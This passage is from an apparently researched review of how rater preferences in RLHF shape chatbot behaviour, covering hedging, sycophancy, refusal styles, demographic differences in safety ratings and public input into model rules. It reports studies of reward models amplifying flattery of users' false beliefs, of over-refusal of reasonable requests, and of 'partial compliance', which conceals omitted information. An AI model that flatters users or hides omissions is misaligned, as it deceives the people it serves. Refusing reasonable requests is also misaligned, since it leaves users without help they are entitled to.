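Most raters like lists, and training exaggerates that preference. Even a rater who likes lists might not want one in every answer, but a chatbot tuned with a weak penalty could produce them almost every time. Raters are almost evenly split on jargon, and training applies the narrow majority's preference to everyone. If the shares had been reversed, with 45.6% in favor, the chatbot would have used jargon only 15% of the time at β = 0.1. A slightly different pool of raters could therefore reverse whether the chatbot usually uses jargon, whereas most raters would still like lists after a moderate change in the pool.

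Zhang and colleagues found that such splits are common. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* acknowledges that one default can't suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. The company planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which would at least stop a narrow majority from deciding how ChatGPT answers everyone.

The jargon result may not reflect what the raters liked. People were less favorable to jargon in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also be more accurate or thorough. If a rater picks it for those reasons, that choice still counts in favor of jargon.

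Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs in which the rejected answer had the trait they wanted to discourage. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the new pairs penalized a format people liked.

### Hedging

A rater can also prefer a confident answer because its tone hides mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They collected 1,500 model answers, using system prompts to make some sound authoritative and others cautious, and giving no such instruction for the rest. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

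Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers, probably because those were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. Assertive answers may deserve somewhat higher scores, since a model has less need to hedge when it can answer reliably. But a reward model trained on such scores would also learn to reward confidence in wrong answers, which the raters presumably didn't want.

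Telling models to sound cautious also raised their refusal rate for reasonable requests from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left these refusals out when they compared factual errors. The increase suggests that hedging and refusing are linked, so training that discourages one may also reduce the other. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any of the other nine faults they examined, including factual errors.

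Hosking and colleagues have weaker evidence about trained chatbots. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models. But the models also differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this finding preliminary.

Newer reward models still penalize hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly. The researchers reduced this penalty without retraining the models. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers, then removed that component before the model computed its score. Average accuracy on a standard test stayed at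 70.1%.

Arena's voters disliked caution, but PRISM's raters gave lower scores to definite opinions on contentious subjects. Hedging every question equally is therefore likely to displease some people.

### Flattery

People who disagree about politics may still all prefer answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) build on this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and work out when training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often.

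Suppose a user states something false, and the starting model agrees with a share p of the time. As before, tuning multiplies each answer's probability by a weight of exp(r/β), so

share agreeing after tuning = p × m_agree / ( p × m_agree + (1 − p) × m_correct )

where m_agree and m_correct are the average weights of the answers that agree with the user and those that correct the error. Agreement becomes more common whenever m_agree is larger. If p is 20% and m_agree is twice m_correct, the share rises to 33%. A model that never agrees with the false belief has nothing to amplify.

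Corrections can become less common even when their average reward is higher than that of agreeing answers. Suppose β = 0.5 and every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 10%, which are especially charming, score 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, but the exponential weights the charming ones so heavily that agreement rises from 20% to 58%.

Shapira and colleagues then measured rewards on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of candidate answers grew, choosing the highest-scoring one led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest, where correction scored higher.

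Fein and colleagues tested reward models only on questions the models could answer correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models ranked it first between 24% and 63% of the time. The intervention that had worked for hedging failed here because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

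Shapira and colleagues conjecture that preference data is more sycophantic when raters judge answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake in a question will probably prefer the answer that repeats it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and Arena's votes both come from such raters. The conjecture is untested, but it fits a result from Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose raters judged answers to somebody else's opinion and chose the flattering version only about half the time. LLM judges chose it in about 75–85% of cases, so replacing these raters with an LLM judge could make a chatbot more flattering.

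That result doesn't show that people are indifferent to flattery. The rewritten answers flattered users openly, with lines such as "your insightful question", and some raters may have liked subtler agreement but found this embarrassing. The even split across 100 pairs could mean either that raters disagreed with each other or that they all liked flattery on some questions and not on others.

Flattering answers can also be short. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although the one in their training experiment did not significantly change it.

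### The wording of refusals

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the manner of a refusal matters. In the study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight answers, or 3,840 prompt-answer pairs in total. Participants imagined asking each question with a given motive. For example, they might ask how companies prevent network intrusions as either an IT specialist or a would-be hacker. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in advance. Half complied fully, and the rest each used one of four refusal strategies.

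Three of the strategies are a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, and a refusal that offers related information. The fourth, which the researchers call partial compliance, is a deliberately vague answer that sounds cooperative, without disclosing that information has been left out. For example, the shopkeeper might learn that shoplifters use various techniques depending on a store's layout and staffing. The table shows how many points each strategy gained or lost on a seven-point scale, compared with a full answer.

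| Strategy | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with related information | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance did best on every measure, including transparency, even though it was the only strategy that concealed the refusal. Participants may not have noticed that anything was missing. They rated it only 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a bare refusal. A shopkeeper who used such an answer to train staff would soon notice the omission, but participants rated each answer immediately and had no real task to complete.

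The imagined motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall, but it affected how people reacted to a refusal. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 0.76 points when the motive was innocent and by 2.05 points when it was malicious. Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants kept to their roles, and the averages don't show how many preferred an open refusal.

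Anthropic's 2022 instruction discouraged evasive answers, which include partial compliance, but these participants had only their own reactions to go by. A developer who trained a chatbot on satisfaction ratings like theirs might get fewer open refusals but more answers with undisclosed omissions.

Current reward models favor different responses. Zheng and colleagues scored all the strategies with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge, and partial compliance often came last among the refusals. Several ranked a bare refusal first when the motive was malicious. Two ranked full compliance first for openly harmful requests whatever the motive, so a chatbot's refusals could depend heavily on which reward model its developer picked. Nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also used partial compliance less than other refusal strategies. The researchers think reward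 models partly explain this, but they didn't train a chatbot with any of them. Written policies that call for an open refusal could also make partial compliance less common.

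## Models trained on the ratings of different social groups

People of different backgrounds sometimes disagree sharply about whether a chatbot's answer is safe, but background explains only a small part of the disagreement among raters. In 2025, researchers tested whether raters' backgrounds matter in training by tuning the same models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. The models differed by three to five points out of 100 in toxicity or emotional awareness. How the researchers combined conflicting ratings affected toxicity more than whether the ratings came from women or men. They didn't measure refusals.

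### Who calls an answer unsafe

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to compare social groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. The researchers took conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer, and asked raters whether its last reply was safe. In one part, 173 raters in the United States and India covered 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings for each. In the other, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of them for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. That left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters.

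Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations, and a single "yes" made a rater's overall rating unsafe. Even under this strict rule, the raters were more lenient than Google's in-house safety experts. In 30% of the 350 conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority of raters said safe. The reverse happened in 4%. A developer who trains on labels from such experts would penalize many answers that most raters accept. The experts, who also write guidelines for raters, may have noticed risks that others missed, or they may have been applying company policy.

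In one conversation from the same data, a user wrote "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of Black raters but 36% of White raters called the reply unsafe, so the majority label would depend on which of the two groups rated it.

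They chose this conversation as an illustration, and it isn't typical. Across all 1,340 conversations, ratings didn't clearly differ by ethnicity alone, and the difference between men and women was probably small. Combinations of traits mattered more. South Asian women were much less likely than White raters to call a conversation safe, while East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call one unsafe. However, the study had only 46 South Asian and 24 other Asian raters, counting both men and women. The effect of age is unclear because Homan and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the text that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption that "unsafe" ratings decreased with age.

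A newer study, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from raters' backgrounds. In it, 100 people rated 150 requests on a scale from 0 (such as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders). These ratings bear more directly on refusal because they concern what users ask for rather than how a chatbot replies. Most of the requests were borderline. Raters disagreed, for example, about a request to know which objects appear most often in academic literature on self-harm.

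Features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits. They point out that the study's design limited these figures, since most of the variation was between requests rather than between raters. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Ethnicity again made no significant difference by itself. Even a small difference in ratings could matter, because training can turn a narrow majority into a near-certain answer.

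### What 1,095 people thought of the same set of answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, studied how such differences affect trained models. They started with 1,761 answers to prompts about gender, written by a model without safety filtering. For some answers, they told the model to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. They then recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, who each rated five answers on five qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

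One user asked why women are "such a pain in the ass", and the model replied that women are a blessing, caring and nurturing. A rater might find this answer kind, stereotyped, or both. When raters called an answer emotionally aware, they also called it stereotyped 33.5% of the time and toxic 20.8% of the time. Raters gave different ratings to the same answer in 85.3% of cases, though this includes mild differences, such as between "agree" and "strongly agree".

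The table shows all the significant differences between groups after controlling for other traits. The first is a difference in odds, which Ali and colleagues summarize as men rating answers 18% less toxic. The last column shows what each odds ratio would mean if 40% of the comparison group agreed that an answer had the quality.

| Group (compared with) | Quality | Odds ratio | Would agree, if 40% of the comparison group did |
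|---|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men (women) | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black participants (White) | Sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Black participants (White) | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
| Aged 51–60 (18–30) | Helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

In their abstract, Ali and colleagues report a 27.9% difference between conservatives and liberals in emotional awareness, but their detailed results show that this difference was in sensitivity and that the difference in emotional awareness was 27%.

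Most of the seven significant differences are probably real. The researchers tested 70 differences, and chance alone would produce only about one with a p-value of 0.01 or less, but all seven had p-values about that low. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

### Tuning models on one group's ratings

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues used DPO to tune two copies of the same model, one on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from both groups. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the one with the better rating. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 and to classify each answer as emotionally aware or not.

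With scores rescaled to 100 points, models tuned on women's ratings averaged 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings averaged 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings averaged 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'.

Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower on it. DPO trains a model only on which answer in a pair is better, so rating every answer equally generously changes neither the comparisons nor the trained model. The difference between the models must therefore have another cause. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or the more generous raters may have given top marks to so many answers that fewer pairs had a clearly better-rated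 answer.

The judge's ratings may also have matched one group's standard more closely. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this doesn't show whether Black and White participants, or liberals and conservatives, would agree with it equally often. If its ratings of emotional awareness are closer to those of White participants, a model that faithfully follows Black participants' preferences could score lower as a result. A fairer test would have members of both groups rate both models' answers.

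Another possibility is that some groups gave less consistent ratings, which would teach a model less. Agreement on toxicity was low within every group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for both women and men, 0.39 for liberals, 0.33 for conservatives, 0.35 for White participants and 0.44 for Black participants, all far below the usual minimum of 0.667. Inconsistency could help explain the lower score of the models tuned on conservatives' ratings. It is a poor explanation for the difference by ethnicity, since Black participants agreed with each other more than White participants did. (The researchers don't give alphas for emotional awareness, which might show a different pattern.)

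Low agreement also means a model tuned on women's ratings doesn't represent a shared female view of toxicity. Women disagreed with each other about as much as men did, and some of that disagreement may come from raters who would give different ratings a week later.

Tuning on all participants' toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. Tuning on all participants' ratings of emotional awareness raised it by only 8.3 points, so differences of 4.6 and 4.9 points are large by comparison. But the comparison by ethnicity rests on little data, because only 138 participants were Black and, with five answers each, they could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

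Ali and colleagues found that differences between groups on one quality didn't significantly carry over to the other. For example, models tuned on women's toxicity ratings didn't detectably differ in emotional awareness from models tuned on men's. They conclude that the choice of group affects only the quality that the group rated. Tuning on either quality still improved the other, however. When the researchers trained on all participants' toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 6.8 points, almost as much as when they trained on emotional awareness directly. Tuning on emotional awareness also made answers less toxic.

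### Keeping, averaging or discarding disagreement

Ali and colleagues also trained models on all participants' toxicity ratings, changing only how they handled disagreements between raters. The middle column of the table is an estimate based on the number of answers and ratings, because the researchers don't report the size of each training set.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Ratings to learn from | Fall in toxicity (points) |
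|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | 24.2 |
| Average them and round | 1,761 | 22.9 |
| Keep the most common rating | 1,761 | 15.8 |
| Keep only the first rater's rating | 1,761 | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | About 260 | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 8.4 points more than a majority vote did, which is more than twice the difference between women's and men's ratings. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that developers shouldn't treat it as noise.

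The model trained on unanimous ratings probably did poorly in large part because it had too little data. Raters differed on roughly 85% of answers, so requiring unanimity would leave only about one answer in seven. Most of the remaining answers may also have been plainly harmless or plainly vile, which would have given the model few examples of anything in between.

Majority voting works badly with so few raters and so many options, which explains its difference from averaging more convincingly than data size does. Both methods leave one rating per answer, although averaging may have produced a different number of usable pairs. Answers had 3.1 raters on average, and each rater chose from five options. Suppose three raters respond to "this answer is toxic" with "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". No option has a majority, so the researchers' rule picks one of the three at random, and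 a third of the time the answer counts as not toxic. The average, rounded, is "agree". If three raters chose at random, all three would differ 48% of the time. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie. This would explain why the majority vote did barely better than using the first rater's rating.

Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, which complicates the researchers' conclusion about disagreement. An average doesn't show whether raters disagreed, since "neutral" from everyone gives the same result as an even split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". Most of the benefit may therefore come from using everyone's rating to place an answer on the scale, rather than from showing the model that people disagreed. The weakness of majority voting in this experiment may also not carry over to ordinary preference pairs, because one option always has a majority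 when three raters choose between two responses, such as a list of shoplifting methods and a refusal.

Two other technical choices had sizable effects. Toxicity fell by 22.5 points when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to three options, and by 19.8 when they reduced them to two. The two-option version left out all neutral ratings, so it too had less data. In a separate test on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points and GRPO by only 2.0. Switching the training method could therefore change a chatbot's toxicity more than replacing male raters with female ones.

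### An earlier test with equal amounts of data

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already tested the effect of disagreement while holding the amount of data constant. Their task was summarizing Reddit posts, and they used an older collection of human choices between two summaries. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 chose the same summary on another. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one covering a range of agreement levels, and one sampled at random.

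They trained a reward model on each set and compared its scores with experts' ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
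| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels was also the best at predicting choices between summaries it hadn't seen. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to tune a small summarizer, this model gave the best results, measured by the words and phrases the summaries shared with a reference text. The reward model trained on the lowest agreement gave the worst results. Training on high agreement alone produced a good reward model, but the summarizer tuned with it didn't improve on two of the three measures.

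This result supports Ali and colleagues' advice against keeping only unanimous ratings, and here a smaller amount of data can't explain it. It also shows that disagreement isn't valuable in itself. When raters split evenly, the label for the better summary is close to random, and 2,000 such labels teach a model very little. The advantage of deliberately covering a range of agreement levels over sampling at random is also uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets were similar, and the random sample did better on factual consistency and fluency.

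Gooding and Mansoor attribute low agreement among raters mainly to summaries of similar quality. They argue that a reward model learns superficial lessons, such as avoiding bad grammar, from comparisons with an obvious winner, and subtler lessons from closer comparisons. Similar quality explains disagreement about summaries better than disagreement about refusals, since raters can split between a full answer and a refusal, which are nothing alike. Adding more comparisons of that kind wouldn't teach a reward model subtler lessons about quality.

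### No refusal counts

Ali and colleagues' results don't show how a group's ratings affect refusals. Their seven models were all "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that developers had trained or edited them to remove most of their tendency to refuse. The answers that participants rated also came from an uncensored model, so participants probably saw few refusals. Lower toxicity scores might even hide a change in refusals, because a tuned model could score low either by replying politely to an insulting question about women or by declining to answer it.

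We found no experiment that trains chatbots on ratings from different human groups and also counts how often they refuse. The closest is *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), which tuned models to predict how particular social groups answer survey questions. It counted a refusal whenever a model failed to give a valid number, even if the model only wrote the number in the wrong format. By this measure, some models refused fairly often before tuning, probably because their safety training taught them to avoid taking sides on controversial issues. Tuning greatly reduced or eliminated these refusals in every model, but the published rates don't compare the effects of different groups' answers.

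In *PluriHarms*, men rated requests as less harmful than women did, so a proper experiment might find that a chatbot tuned on women's choices refuses the shopkeeper slightly more often than one tuned on men's. This prediction is weak because a rater can consider a question risky and still prefer a helpful answer to a refusal.

To test this, researchers would need a model that still refuses, pairs of responses that let raters choose between a refusal and an answer, and many test prompts. Suppose one group's ratings produced a chatbot that refuses 10% of harmless questions and another's produced one that refuses 13.5%, a difference the same size as the one in toxicity. On XSTest's 250 harmless questions, the chatbots would refuse 25 and about 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this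 size, or fewer if both chatbots tended to refuse the same ones.

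## Asking wider publics about contentious questions

Since 2023, several projects have asked members of the public how chatbots should handle contentious subjects, but most did not train a chatbot on the answers. The main exception is an experiment in which Anthropic trained two chatbots that differed only in their written principles, one set chosen by the company and the other written by a sample of Americans. The chatbot with the public's principles seems to have declined more often to give political opinions, but it was more willing to answer factual questions that some people dispute. People also disagree about whether companies should defer to the public on such matters, and the answer depends partly on what purpose raters are meant to serve.

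### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. The participants were born in 75 countries. Those in the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and quotas kept any one region from dominating the rest of the sample. The full sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

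Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Each then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people around them disagree about. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

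Unlike a preference pair, a slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer. But people use sliders differently, so one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 90.

When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models, the order depended on who was rating and what they discussed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly.

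Refusals lowered a model's scores, and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" lowered them less. But refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a small panel chooses a chatbot for everyone. They drew a panel at random, found the model its members rated highest on average, and measured how much a wider population liked that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. To see why, suppose 60% of the public would rather the chatbot answer the shopkeeper's question with the list of shoplifting methods than refuse. A random panel of ten still has a 17% chance of a majority for refusal and a 20% chance of a tie. With a panel of 100, the chance of a majority for refusal is about 2%.

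The makeup of the panel mattered too. Panels of 100 American men made worse choices for the US population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't white.

Better recruitment has limits, however. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they picked it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but they still chose a different model more than half the time. These tests used ratings of existing chatbots, so they don't show how a chatbot trained on each panel's ratings would behave.

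### When every candidate answer is alike

A wider pool of raters also makes little difference if the answers they compare all reflect the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want from chatbots with what 21 models wrote. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples, 15,000 people in all, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

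The researchers used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. For most of the 60 everyday prompts, participants chose among four answers: one from each end of a scale, a balanced one, and the default from Meta's Llama 3.3.

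People's preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases where participants chose Llama's default answer, so it may understate how many people like what models normally write. The models leaned less strongly this way in other languages, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

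Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. One rater wants an answer that draws on the user's faith, but all four answers she is shown give secular advice. She can only choose the one she dislikes least, and hiring more religious raters wouldn't add a faith-based answer to the choices. When models wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one that emphasized survival 30% of the time. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

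Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested the effect on trained models. They used PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidate answers: repeated answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately diverse answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o simulated raters who always preferred a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers tuned Llama models on its choices, using DPO and other methods, and had GPT-4o judge whether the tuned models expressed that value more than the originals did. With either of the first two sets, the tuned models won about half the time, about what chance would produce. With the diverse set, they won about 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that even perfectly consistent raters have little influence on a chatbot when the candidate answers are too similar. It doesn't measure the influence of real raters, because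 GPT-4o both labeled the training data and judged the results.

The researchers used the diverse method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment. Its raters were 3,603 paid annotators, separate from the 15,000 survey participants but from the same five countries. They made 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see where raters disagreed. To learn whether Indians and Americans want different refusals, though, researchers would have to deliberately include refusals among the candidate answers.

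### Rules written by the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for principles instead of ratings. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults took part, in a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who weren't familiar with generative AI.

Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, which left 275 statements.

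Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each statement by what they call group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, it scores only 0.57, even though about 83% of all participants support it. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in.

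*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because neither group can get a principle adopted without considerable support from the other. But it protects only minorities that vote differently enough for the software to detect them. If people with disabilities are spread across both groups, they have no more power to block a principle than in an ordinary vote.

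The public's set had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half of the ideas overlapped. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one chatbot on each set of principles and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness, the training prompts and the random seeds. The chatbots handled contentious subjects differently.

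| Subject | Chatbot with Anthropic's principles | Chatbot with the public's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from political opinion surveys | Declined less often | Declined more often |
| Whether the moon landing was faked | Refused to answer | Explained at length why the evidence shows it was real |
| Whether to legalize murder | Refused to make suggestions | Said it couldn't recommend this |
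| A shopper with too many items in the express lane | Declined to judge the shopper | Suggested giving people the benefit of the doubt |

The researchers attribute the first two differences to the public's emphasis on objectivity. Being objective about the moon landing means following the evidence, but on a question such as abortion, the chatbot apparently applied the principle by not giving an opinion. The same principle can therefore reduce refusals on one kind of contentious question and increase them on another.

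The evidence for these differences is limited. Huang and colleagues inferred the extra political refusals partly from a test in which the public's chatbot was 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every US political group. They don't give refusal rates, and two of them wrote the other prompts to bring out differences. Still, they compared trained chatbots with only the principles changed, which is stronger evidence about refusals than most comparisons of rater groups.

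The two chatbots had nearly identical scores for math, general knowledge and helpfulness, though the public's chatbot showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. In a comparison of harmlessness, the other chatbot led by a barely significant 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time.

Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's raters gave lower scores to answers that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic. Yet when Americans wrote rules, they asked for impartiality, and the resulting chatbot seems to have declined to give opinions more often. People may support neutrality in principle but find it annoying in a conversation. This explanation is uncertain because the two projects had different participants. If it is right, a company that asks people for principles could end up with a more reticent chatbot than if it asked the same people to rate answers.

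### OpenAI compares the public's views with its rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the company's Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom lived in the US. Participants, who didn't read the Spec, ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts whose ideal answer is a matter of opinion. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

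GPT-5 agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

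OpenAI tried two ways of finding changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. A model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the rankings and explanations, and recognized that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference that the automated approach missed.

After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, including a change to the rules on political content, and postponed or rejected others. It was wary of permissive rules that could allow mass manipulation. Participants had judged each prompt separately, so they had little reason to think about a campaign sending tailored political messages to thousands of voters. OpenAI also put off allowing erotica for adults, but announced in October 2025 that it would do so (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025,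 *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company didn't check its final proposals with the participants, and the study didn't measure whether the changes affected ChatGPT's refusals.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, which gives the reasons behind the participants' preferences. The participants had rated possible criteria for each answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants didn't want the chatbot to comply, even with advice that stayed within the law. They favored a clear moral objection, but also a neutral tone that didn't scold the manager.

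The researchers also made a shorter list of up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. Under the list for the manager's request, the chatbot should warn about the legal risks and challenge the stereotype, but the moral objection and the neutral tone are left out. The shorter list is easier to apply, but it doesn't show that people wanted conflicting things.

To check the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 newcomers, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also used the criteria to score five versions of GPT-5, and an internal version that complies more often with potentially harmful requests scored lowest. These participants therefore seem to have wanted more caution than Chatbot Arena's users, perhaps because they were judging answers to other people's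 requests.

### What raters are for

Whether a company should follow the public's view of the hiring request depends on why it asked for that view. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, which Coyne calls extension. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. The table applies these roles to the manager's request.

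| Role of raters | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What to do if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
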